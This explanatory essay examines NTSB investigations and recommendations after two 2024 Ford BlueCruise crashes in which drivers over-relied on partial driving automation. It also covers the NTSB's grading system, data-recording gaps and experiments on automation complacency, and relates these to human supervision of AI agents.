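# Recommendations after accidents in which users over-trusted partially automated systems

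## Partial automation, over-trust and the role of accident investigators

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Drivers sometimes rely on it too much, and some of them crash. Accident investigators establish what happened and recommend changes that might prevent similar crashes, such as limits on where the system will run, better ways of keeping the driver attentive, data recording and duties for employers. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work and has investigated many such crashes since the first fatal one, in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Investigators of aircraft and ship accidents encountered over-reliance on automation long before cars could steer themselves. People who supervise AI assistants and agents now have a job comparable to the driver's,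 so the investigators' recommendations are worth examining for those systems too.

### What a Level 2 system leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its J3016 standard. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both at once, which is called "partial automation". From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is on. Level 3 and Level 4 systems work only under limited conditions. At Level 3 a person must take over when prompted, but at Level 4 nobody has to. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a human could. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for (road type, speed, weather) its operational design domain, or operating domain for short. According to the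 NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, the cars that consumers can buy go no higher than Level 2.

A typical Level 2 system combines two older features. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and following distance, and lane centering keeps the car between the lines. The driver does everything else, which is mostly watching the road. Under SAE's definition, a Level 2 system has only a limited ability to detect and respond to objects and events, so it will not recognise some hazards. The driver must notice the hazard, notice that the car is not responding, and act, possibly without any warning. Some versions, such as Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, but they are still Level 2 systems and the driver must still watch the road.

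These systems are common. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the NTSB's report on two BlueCruise crashes, cites a study of 2023 models from nine large manufacturers, not including Tesla, which found that 54% had lane centering and 68% had adaptive cruise control. It is doubtful that the combination makes driving safer. The report also cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 capability did not crash less than the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems, but the NTSB reasonably concludes that Level 2 is mainly a convenience. If so, it has little proven safety benefit to offset the risk that drivers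 stop paying attention.

### Why people watch badly, and four words for what goes wrong

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial process control. She argued that designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that same operator the parts they could not automate. One of those parts is monitoring the automatic system for failures, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Her second irony was that an operator who takes over from a failing system needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong, but has had less practice, because the machine has been doing the routine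 work.

The NTSB has reached the same view from its crash investigations. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, it calls humans "poor monitors of automation" and cites decades of research across industries. A driver has less time to react than many of the operators Bainbridge wrote about, because a car at 70 mph covers about 100 feet every second.

Four terms describe how the supervision breaks down, and writers on the subject often blur them.

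Over-trust is a driver's mistaken belief that the system can do more, or do it more reliably, than it can. Overreliance is behaviour in which the driver leaves to the system something that he or she was supposed to do or check. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A driver may wrongly believe that the car will always brake for a stopped truck and still watch the road out of habit or nerves. Another may know that the car might not brake but answer a text message anyway because the road looks empty. Automation complacency is a decline in attention that sets in when a system has worked well so far, often without the driver deciding to pay less attention. Misuse means using the system in a way that its maker forbids or did not intend, such as watching a phone while the system drives. According to the NTSB, complacency can lead to unintended mind-wandering or deliberate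 misuse.

"Misuse" has a wider sense in the research literature. *Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, gave the field four terms. "Use" meant voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" meant relying on it too much, which included failing to monitor it. "Disuse" meant neglecting automation that would have helped, for instance after hearing too many false alarms. "Abuse" meant that designers and managers automated functions without due regard for the effect on the people involved. The NTSB, by contrast, names overreliance and misuse separately. In 2026 it attributed one BlueCruise driver's distraction to "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation.

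They treated trust as one of several influences on reliance, along with workload, risk and people's confidence in their own ability, so a recommendation that corrects drivers' beliefs may not change how they drive. By including abuse, they also placed part of the responsibility on whoever decided what to automate. A remedy may itself lead to disuse, since drivers who find an alert tiresome may ignore it or switch it off.

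The distinction between belief and behaviour also affects what investigators can prove. A camera may show where the driver was looking, and a sensor may show whether anyone was holding the wheel, but investigators have to infer what the driver believed from interviews or from the behaviour itself. The causes that the NTSB stated for the two BlueCruise crashes therefore name overreliance, which is a behaviour. The distinction applies to remedies too. A clearer manual can at best change what the driver believes, while a system that does not run outside its operating domain limits what the driver can do, whatever he or she believes.

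### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB is an independent federal agency with about 400 employees and a five-member Board, and it reports directly to Congress. Suffern and Birch (2019) note in *NTSB Investigations and the Party Process* that it has "no regulatory authority" over industry. Under section 1131 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Board must investigate every civil aircraft accident but chooses which highway crashes to investigate. Its conclusions about partial automation therefore rest on a small, selected set of crashes. Investigators can learn from these crashes how a failure happens, but not how often.

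Manufacturers take part in the investigations. The NTSB designates outside organisations as "parties" when they have technical knowledge it needs, and Ford was a party to both BlueCruise investigations, alongside local or state police. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, nobody in a legal or litigation position may serve, and all party members report to the NTSB. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy but do not take part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They may submit proposed findings and recommendations, which go into a public file called the docket. Other government agencies may also join an investigation, but by law they cannot take part in deciding the cause.

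A company that helps establish the facts about its own product has a conflict of interest. Excluding it from the analysis partly addresses this, but doesn't help when the facts are hard to get. The NTSB complained in 2026 that, because no federal rule requires cars to record what a Level 2 system was doing, critical information remains inconsistent and inaccessible to police and investigators.

An investigation yields its results in a fairly fixed order, although, as the NTSB's *The Investigative Process* points out, the phases overlap.

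1. The factual record comes first: vehicle data, road layout, interviews, the driver's history. Specialists write factual reports and place them in the docket.
2. In the analysis, the staff reconstruct the sequence of events and weigh explanations, drawing on outside research where the crash alone cannot settle a question.
3. The findings are numbered conclusions from the analysis. Some of them rule things out. The BlueCruise report has twenty, and the first two list factors, such as the weather and the mechanical condition of the Fords, that played no part.
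4. The probable cause is a formal statement, usually a few sentences long, of why the accident happened. It can name contributing factors as well, including a manufacturer's design or a regulator's inaction.
5. Safety recommendations ask named recipients to do specific things.

The Board adopts major reports at a public meeting, where parties to the investigation may not address it. The NTSB aims to finish reports within 12 to 24 months, and since 2024 it has been required by law to explain the delay to Congress when a report takes more than two years. The BlueCruise report took about 25 months, but the NTSB can issue recommendations at any point in an investigation.

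An NTSB finding of probable cause does not establish legal liability. Under a federal rule, *Nature of investigation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, NTSB investigations have "no adverse parties" and are not conducted to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code also forbids the use of any part of a Board report in a civil action for damages arising from the matter it covers. A company can therefore help investigators with less fear that their conclusions will be used against it in court. Britain has separate investigation branches for air, sea and rail, and France has separate bureaus for civil aviation, land transport and the sea. Like the NTSB, these bodies investigate to prevent accidents rather than to apportion blame, and they issue safety recommendations that the recipients are free to decline.

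### Recommendations, replies and grades

A safety recommendation has a number, a recipient and a requested action. In "H-26-1", "H" stands for highway, "26" for the year 2026 and "1" for the order of issue. The NTSB sends each recommendation to whoever it thinks is best able to act. Its *Safety Recommendations* lists federal and state agencies, manufacturers, operators, labour unions and trade organisations among the possible recipients.

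Since 2018 Congress has required the NTSB to show its reasoning. Under section 1117(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the report must contain, for each recommendation:

- a brief summary of how the Board collected and analysed the accident information most relevant to it;
- a description of any outside studies, reports or experts the Board used, with the safety benefits and other effects that each identified;
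- a brief summary of any steps already taken by regulated companies, so far as the Board knows of them, that were consistent with the recommendation. Three examples are enough.

Recommendations that only ask someone to circulate existing rules or best practices are exempt. In practice the NTSB can meet the requirement with little text. An appendix to the BlueCruise report refers to page ranges in the analysis and, for several recommendations, marks the third item "not applicable". The section also does not expressly require a cost estimate, so the NTSB can recommend a measure without working out what it would cost every manufacturer, a question that a regulator would have to address before imposing it.

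The NTSB asks for a reply to each recommendation within 90 days, or 30 if it is urgent. A private company may decline to reply, and the NTSB (2026) wrote to Ford's chief executive that it "would appreciate a response". The Secretary of Transportation, however, must reply within 90 days under section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. The reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for what it accepts and reasons for what it refuses. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) updated its internal procedure for handling NTSB recommendations in July 2026, replacing an order from 1994. Its agencies must now meet NTSB representatives at least quarterly about open recommendations and alert the department's leadership to any that have stalled, including over regulatory costs.

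The NTSB then grades the response, and regrades it as matters develop. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the grades, of which these are the main ones:

| Grade | When the NTSB gives it |
|---|---|
| Open, Await Response | Automatically, when it issues the recommendation |
| Open, Acceptable Response | The recipient plans an action that would comply once completed |
| Open, Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans something different that would meet the same objective |
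| Open, Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees, or is moving too slowly, and the NTSB wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, Acceptable Action | The recipient has completed an action that complies |
| Closed, Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has met the objective by another route |
| Closed, Reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the NTSB that it should not, need not or cannot act |
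| Closed, Superseded | A newer recommendation includes the necessary elements of this one |
| Closed, Unacceptable Action | The recipient still disagrees and the NTSB sees no point in further argument, or the recipient has missed the time goals |

The status "Open, Acceptable Response" means only that there is a satisfactory plan, and a recommendation can keep that status for years while nothing changes on the road. A closed recommendation may not have been carried out either, because the NTSB closes some after giving up on them.

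The totals also need careful reading, because closure figures can overstate how often recipients act on recommendations. The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967. In 2025 it closed 67 as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, so nearly nine in ten closures were acceptable. These figures exclude open recommendations. Closure usually takes several years, and the NTSB can keep a recommendation open for as long as it thinks it might still persuade a resistant recipient.

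### The regulator's powers

A different body, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has the power to compel car manufacturers to act. It is part of the Department of Transportation and writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which bind everyone who sells new cars in the country. Standards must be practicable and objective enough to test, and they take time to put in place. NHTSA issued its rule requiring automatic emergency braking in May 2024, but most vehicles do not have to comply until September 2029.

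NHTSA can also act against defects in cars already on the road. It can open an investigation and, if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety, seek a recall requiring the manufacturer to fix the defect. It can therefore address a Level 2 system even where no standard for such systems exists. In 2020, for example, the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate whether the foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot, and drivers' ability to use it outside its operating domain, posed an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA also has the power to collect information, and since 2021 it has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

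The NTSB, by contrast, can only publish its findings and make or repeat recommendations. Because of this division of powers, it often makes similar recommendations to two recipients. In 2026, it asked Ford to improve driver monitoring in its new cars and asked NHTSA to require comparable improvements from every manufacturer selling Level 2 cars.

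## From crash evidence to recommendations: the two Ford BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's recommendations to Ford and NHTSA came out of two crashes, eight days apart in early 2024, that it investigated together. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a car that had stopped in a highway lane at night, and neither the driver nor the Mach-E braked or steered before impact. Missing evidence shaped the recommendations as much as the available evidence did, some of which is precise to a fifth of a second.

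### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

The Ford driver, a 44-year-old man, had left a friend's home in San Antonio about half an hour earlier and was driving back to Houston. At 9:48 p.m. he was in the centre lane of Interstate 10, where the limit was 70 mph, following directions on the console screen to a charging station. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, and the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph. The Honda spun, rolled onto its roof and came to rest on the left shoulder. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford driver had minor injuries.

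The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the legal limit in Texas, which could have contributed to the stop.

A woman driving a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford told investigators that she had come upon the Honda suddenly and changed lanes fast to miss it. In her mirror, she saw another vehicle hit the Honda 5 to 15 seconds later, by her various estimates. The Ford driver told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford's representatives that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the screen. He declined, through his lawyer, to speak to the NTSB.

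### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

At 3:16 a.m. two cars were stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone where the speed limit dropped from 55 mph to 45. According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis came up the left lane, swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers farther on. The Ford followed at 72.4 mph. It struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, and both cars then hit a Toyota Corolla that was passing in the centre lane. The two men killed were the Prius driver, who had been standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

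The Ford driver, a 23-year-old woman, had minor injuries. She told state police that the car had been in "auto drive" and that she had been driving no faster than 64 mph. She also acknowledged drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of impact at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test three and a half hours after the crash. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. A separate blood sample contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but the available reports gave no collection time, so it proved little about her condition while driving. A picture taken by the car's driver-facing camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object that looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

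### How the NTSB inferred overreliance

No instrument measures overreliance, so the staff had to build the case in steps.

Investigators first ruled out other explanations. In San Antonio the weather was clear, street lights lit the road, and the Ford had no earlier mechanical fault. The driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so he was probably familiar with BlueCruise. Police saw no sign that he was drunk, but they relied on an officer's roadside check because Texas does not automatically require a toxicology test after a fatal crash. The NTSB also found no evidence of fatigue. A single camera frame shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open, but in the same few seconds the gaze tracker recorded him looking back and forth between the console and the windshield, which does not suggest he was asleep.

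The second step was to show that neither the driver nor the car had reacted in either crash. In both Fords, the airbag control module recorded no braking or evasive steering in the five seconds before the crash.

The staff next worked out what each driver could have seen, because a missing reaction means little if there was no time to react. In San Antonio, the road ran straight for 1,300 feet before the Honda, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Neither the Chevrolet driver nor the Ford driver remembered any lights on the Honda. But police video showed its hazard lights flashing after the crash, and the NTSB's laboratory found a stretched filament in one of the rear bulbs. A filament stretches if it is hot when the impact jolts it, so the brake light or the parking light had been on. In Philadelphia, where the road curved, the clear view was at least 524 feet, which gave the driver about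 5 seconds at the Ford's speed, or nearly 8 at the speed limit.

In both crashes, the driver of a car ahead had avoided the stopped vehicle, which the NTSB counted as further evidence that an attentive driver could have responded. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the Chevrolet driver got past only narrowly and the Genesis driver still crashed. The NTSB concluded only that an attentive driver would have had time to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it. For Philadelphia, its analysis assumed that this driver was keeping to the 45 mph limit.

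The staff next examined the drivers' attention. In San Antonio, the car had warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. In the last 5 seconds, he looked ahead for a total of about one second. To judge whether such brief glances were enough, the staff drew on a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in which people who saw brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. Stopped cars on a quiet highway at night are similarly rare. The Philadelphia driver had received one warning to look at the road, 26 seconds before impact. After that, the system classed her gaze as directed at the road. The NTSB later showed that the system would do the same for a driver looking at a phone held in that line of sight.

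The NTSB's last step was to infer overreliance from how each driver had been inattentive. The San Antonio driver understood what BlueCruise could and could not do and had already received two warnings, but still only glanced at the road. The Philadelphia driver had received a warning and then apparently used her phone in a place where the camera would not trigger another warning.

The Board determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of disengagement from driving and distraction "stemming from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system". The inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane. For Philadelphia, the Board first named "impairment from alcohol that may have been worsened by cannabis use", then distraction, probably from a phone,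 which it attributed to "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation. The contributing factors were the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed management with BlueCruise.

When the NTSB (2026) announced its results, it said overreliance had contributed to both crashes. That is accurate, but it doesn't show that alcohol and speed contributed much more than overreliance to the Philadelphia crash.

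### The six recommendations

In the body of the report each recommendation follows the findings that support it, so it is possible to pair them up.

| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | Findings behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | US Department of Transportation | Guidelines for makers of Level 2 systems, covering concurrent use of other safety features, designs that keep drivers engaged, complacency and misuse, and maximum speeds | 20: the lack of federal guidance has led to safety-critical gaps in design |
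| H-26-2 | NHTSA | A requirement that new Level 2 cars notify their maker of crashes that fall under NHTSA's reporting order | 10 to 12: Ford's data programmes could not reliably identify such crashes, and NHTSA's database is probably incomplete |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | An amended recorder rule, so that new Level 2 cars record the system's availability, engagement, refusals to engage, driver alerts and faults | 13 and 14: without a rule, critical data remain inconsistent and inaccessible |
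| H-26-4 | NHTSA | A requirement for driver monitoring that adds up short glances away, can tell the road from a phone held in front of it, and repeats its alerts soon enough | 18: the US urgently needs performance standards for driver monitoring |
| H-26-5 | Ford | The same improvements to monitoring in its new cars | 15 to 17: brief looks at the road reset the alert timer, and the camera could not distinguish the road from a phone in the line of sight |
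| H-26-6 | Ford | Automatic emergency braking that stays on during BlueCruise, and tighter limits on speeding | 19: drivers could switch the braking off and set speeds up to 20 mph over the limit |

The NTSB makes recommendations about hazards it finds during an investigation, whether or not they contributed to the accident. Emergency braking, for example, was switched on in both Fords, so the part of H-26-6 that would keep it on would not have prevented either crash. The missing data behind H-26-2 and H-26-3 did not cause the crashes either. This practice is sensible for prevention, but a recommendation in a crash report is not in itself evidence that the measure would have saved the people who died.

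The Philadelphia statement listed alcohol first, yet none of the six new recommendations deals with it. The NTSB instead repeated H-22-22, its 2022 request that NHTSA require new cars to have technology that detects an alcohol-impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. Congress had already set a November 2024 deadline for a rule on impaired driving technology. NHTSA published an early notice in January 2024, received more than 18,000 comments, and expected to finish analysing them by November 2026, with no date for a proposed rule.

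### The dispute over complacency as an explanation

One can accept all of these measurements and still object to the conclusion. In *Human Factors and Folk Models*, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) used automation complacency as their main example of a concept that seems to explain a failure but only renames it. When an operator misses something, an investigator who already knows what the operator should have noticed calls the failure complacency, then cites complacency as its cause. Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that such claims are nearly impossible to refute, since any failure to look in the right place can count as support. They wanted researchers to describe what people did rather than infer uncertain states of mind.

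Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) defended the concept of complacency in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of the experiments, by tying it to measurable behaviour. They considered a person complacent when the person monitored an automated system less often than some standard required and the system's performance observably suffered. Experiments had repeatedly found that people who supervised an automated task while doing other tasks by hand missed more of its failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. Both experts and beginners showed this pattern, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

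The San Antonio crash meets this test fairly well. The driver's job was to monitor, and the NTSB calculated that he had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. Europe's new-car assessment programme expects a monitoring system to warn a driver who has looked away for 10 seconds in a 30-second period. He also had a competing task, finding a charging station, and the laboratory effect appeared when participants had competing tasks.

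The measurements do not establish that BlueCruise made the driver look away. The probable cause describes his distraction as "stemming from" overreliance, which the NTSB defines in a footnote as using an automated system without properly monitoring it or in situations for which it was not designed. By that definition, anyone who stares at a screen while BlueCruise is on is over-relying on it, whatever the reason, so explaining the distraction by overreliance is close to circular. Drivers also look at navigation screens for too long in cars with no automation. To show that the automation mattered, the NTSB cited several studies of people driving on real roads, who did more things unrelated to driving and looked away for longer with partial automation on than when driving manually. Those studies make the causal claim plausible for this driver, but they cannot show what he would have done without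 BlueCruise.

The Philadelphia case is much weaker. The driver's recorded gaze pointed forward, so the finding that she was not watching the road depends on a photograph of something that resembles a phone and on her failure to react, which heavy drinking alone could explain. Complacency is also supposed to develop through experience of a system that works. The NTSB could not find out how familiar she was with BlueCruise, and wireless data show that the last stretch of automated driving began less than two minutes before impact, so any complacency must have come largely from earlier driving of which there is no record. There is also no direct evidence that she held the phone at that height to avoid an alert, as the NTSB suggests, since people hold phones there for other reasons. The NTSB's analysis attributes her disengagement "at least partially" to overreliance and complacency, but its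 formal probable cause omits that qualification.

This criticism does not undermine most of the recommendations. H-26-4 and H-26-5 depend on the observation that drivers could look away repeatedly, or probably look at a phone, without the car alerting them at the critical moment. That observation describes performance, as Dekker and Hollnagel preferred, and it holds whether the driver was complacent, drunk or lost. The label matters more for measures aimed at drivers' beliefs, such as clearer manuals. Since the San Antonio driver seems to have known the system's limits, better information would probably not have helped him.

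According to Newsday, Ford says that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and that the car monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. The first claim is undisputed, but the second is hard to reconcile with the cars' records, which show that the monitoring system classed the driver as attentive in the last five seconds before each crash.

The NTSB found no mechanical defect that predated the crash in either Ford, and prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence. According to Newsday, that case was still awaiting a trial date when the Board met. These findings and charges give some support to the defence that nothing in either car was broken and that a drunk driver caused the deaths in Philadelphia. But alcohol cannot explain the inattention of the Ford driver in San Antonio, where the drunk driver was in the other car. A car can also work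 exactly as its maker intended and still have an unsafe design. NHTSA decides whether a design amounts to a safety defect, and WardsAuto reported that the agency's Office of Defects Investigation had also opened an inquiry.

### What the cars did not record

Each Ford carried several recorders. The airbag module stored speed, braking and steering, as federal rules require, and a second module belonged to the driver-monitoring camera. A third, which the NTSB calls the BlueCruise module, should have stored what the forward sensors detected, whether the car issued a collision warning, and a few images of the road. Ford also collected some driving data wirelessly. Ford had set up all of this recording voluntarily, except for the airbag module's, but much of it failed to provide the data investigators needed.

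In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the impact had cut the module's power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so the car still had electricity. Why the module recorded nothing remains unknown, and without its data nobody can say whether the sensors detected the Honda. The wireless programme that continuously logs BlueCruise had stopped 5 minutes and 30 seconds before the impact.

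The same module worked in Philadelphia, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last two seconds before a crash. At the start of those two seconds, the sensors were tracking a moving vehicle, almost certainly the Genesis, as it left the Ford's path. They did not register the stationary Elantra until 0.4 seconds before impact. The NTSB therefore could not tell when the Genesis had changed lanes or how long it had blocked the Ford driver's view. This matters for the finding that she had an adequate opportunity to respond, because the 5 seconds of clear view are based on the shape of the road, and with a car in the way she may have had much less. A longer recording would probably have shown how much time she had.

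The evidence is also incomplete for one of the stated contributing factors. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control reads the speed limit from road signs or a stored map and lets the driver set a speed up to 20 mph above it. No recorder on the car stores whether this feature is on or what limit it has detected. The NTSB reasoned that it must have been off in Philadelphia, because 72 mph is more than 20 mph above the posted limit of 45. But the car's map still held the old limit of 55, which would have allowed a set speed of up to 75. The inference therefore holds only if the camera had read the 45 mph signs. The NTSB thought it should have, since the signs were clearly visible and the car gives the camera priority over the map, but it had no data to confirm this. Either way, the car permitted the speed, so the criticism of Ford's design stands, though it remains uncertain which part of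 the design failed.

The data that existed were hard to access. Police in both cities downloaded the airbag module data themselves, but Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the rest, using a special tool from the camera system's supplier. The NTSB said that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could even have established that BlueCruise was on.

### How the crashes came to light

Ford did not learn of either crash from its cars. It heard about the San Antonio crash on 8 March, nearly two weeks later, because the driver had posted about it on a forum for Mach-E owners that Ford's staff read. The NTSB told Ford about the Philadelphia crash on 4 April, a month after it happened. Two days earlier, a state police officer had asked an NTSB investigator whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise.

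The Philadelphia car's emergency-call feature started dialling 911 about two seconds after impact and got through about seven minutes later, possibly to a call centre across the river in New Jersey. The data it sent included nothing about BlueCruise. The feature is off by default and was probably off in the San Antonio car. Ford's other wireless programmes did not transmit whether the airbags had gone off, the most obvious sign of a serious crash.

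These delays weaken the main federal source of information on partial automation, the crash reports that manufacturers must send to NHTSA under its Standing General Order 2021-01. A crash qualifies if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. When the two crashes happened, manufacturers had one day to report the most serious kinds and five days to report the others. NHTSA amended the order on 16 June 2025, and the deadline is now five days for all qualifying crashes. The change would have made little difference here, because the deadline runs from the day the manufacturer learns of the crash. Ford filed its San Antonio report the day after it read the forum post. The order gives companies no reason to find out more about their crashes, because a company that collects little information can comply fully and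 report very few.

Reporting is uneven across manufacturers. The NTSB counted 2,439 Level 2 reports from Tesla between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of all those in the database. The next two manufacturers filed 99 and 60, and Ford filed 35. Tesla listed wireless data as its source for 83% of its reports. Ford listed it for two, and according to the description in one of those, the driver had told the company.

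Tesla's cars detect and transmit crashes that Ford would hear about only by chance, so Tesla's 70-fold lead in reports does not mean its cars have 70 times as many such crashes. The NTSB regards the size of the gap as a sign that other companies' crashes go unreported. But telematics (the wireless transmission of vehicle data) may not explain the whole gap. Without the reports Tesla attributed to it, about 415 remain, still four times the total of the next manufacturer. Some of that difference could reflect more cars, more miles with the automation on, or more crashes per mile. Nobody can use the published counts to separate these factors, because the database does not show how far people drove with the systems engaged.

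### From the 2017 requests to H-26-2 and H-26-3

The NTSB had asked for better data nine years earlier, in three linked recommendations it issued in 2017 after the Williston crash. It asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need to understand an automated control system's part in a crash (H-17-37). It asked NHTSA to use that definition as the benchmark for new vehicles, with the data readily available to investigators and regulators (H-17-39). It also asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format and to require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with the automation on (H-17-40).

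The weakness in this sequence was that NHTSA could not apply a definition the department had not written. By 2020 neither had taken suitable action, and the NTSB graded all three responses unacceptable. The 2021 reporting order then met part of the request. In December 2024 NHTSA also amended its rule on event data recorders, lengthening the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raising the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten. The amendment added nothing about automation. A plan to consult on automation data was on the government's regulatory agenda in autumn 2024, but NHTSA withdrew it in 2025.

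In March 2026 the NTSB closed the three old recommendations as unacceptable and superseded them with H-26-3, which drops the step that had stalled. The new recommendation cites the existing recorder rule, part 563 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and lists the minimum data itself. Unusually, the NTSB graded it "Open, Unacceptable Response" from the day it was issued. H-26-2 addresses a separate problem, which is that a manufacturer cannot report a crash it has not heard of.

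As the NTSB describes them, European rules already go further than American ones. The European Union has required new car models since July 2022, and all new passenger cars since July 2024, to have a recorder that stores the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rule does not mention partial automation by name, but it covers adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, and a record of both would normally show whether a Level 2 system was on. Manufacturers that sell in both markets therefore already build recorders of roughly the kind H-26-3 calls for, which makes it harder to argue that the technology is not ready.

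H-26-3 would still leave some questions from these two crashes unanswered. Its minimum list covers whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. The list omits what the sensors detected, although the NTSB listed hazard detection among the missing information in its finding. A recorder that met only the minimum might therefore not show whether a car like the San Antonio Ford had detected the obstacle. H-26-3 also does not repeat the earlier demand that investigators have ready access to the data. Bringing the data under part 563 may improve access, since the police could download the airbag modules without Ford.

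Owner consent is a practical difficulty for H-26-2. Ford's cars transmit data only if the owner agrees, and an owner can later stop sharing data and keep BlueCruise. A requirement to notify the manufacturer would have to override that choice or let some crashes go unreported. Neither new recommendation mentions the mileage reports recommended in H-17-40, so even if NHTSA adopted both in full, it would have a more complete count of Level 2 crashes but could not calculate a crash rate.

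## What experiments show about keeping users engaged

Experiments show that reminders bring drivers' eyes back to the road, but some drivers who are looking straight at an obstacle still wait for the car to respond. Drivers also learn how long they can look away or let go of the wheel before the system warns them. The NTSB's requests on driver monitoring rest on the assumption that a driver who keeps watching the road will see a hazard and respond to it, and the experiments support only part of that.

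### Monitoring alongside other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first experimental evidence that automation makes people worse at noticing its failures. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

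For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it caught) stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

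This last result suggests that a Level 2 driver, who officially has little to do except monitor, should monitor well until he or she adds another task, such as finding a charging station or answering a message. That supports measures aimed at phones and screens. The result may be too optimistic for driving, though. The simulation must have produced malfunctions fairly often for reliability to change every ten minutes, whereas a driver may go months without meeting a stopped car in the lane. The vigilance research that Bainbridge cited suggests that attention fades in such uneventful conditions.

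The experiment doesn't point to an obvious remedy either, since no manufacturer will make its steering less dependable to keep customers alert.

### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and still hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees on a closed track. The car had special software that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Each participant followed a robot-controlled car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h (about 43 mph). The lead car then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to react. The Philadelphia crash began similarly, when the car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles.

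In the first of three experiments, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders. The car braked for an obstacle on its own. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, one of them for almost 40 seconds, and another participant was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The remaining 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. All of them received reminders if they looked away for too long, but the instructions and the type of reminder varied.

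| Instructions | What the reminders enforced | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual stressing the duty to supervise | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Half-hour class on the system's limits, with videos | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| The same class | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

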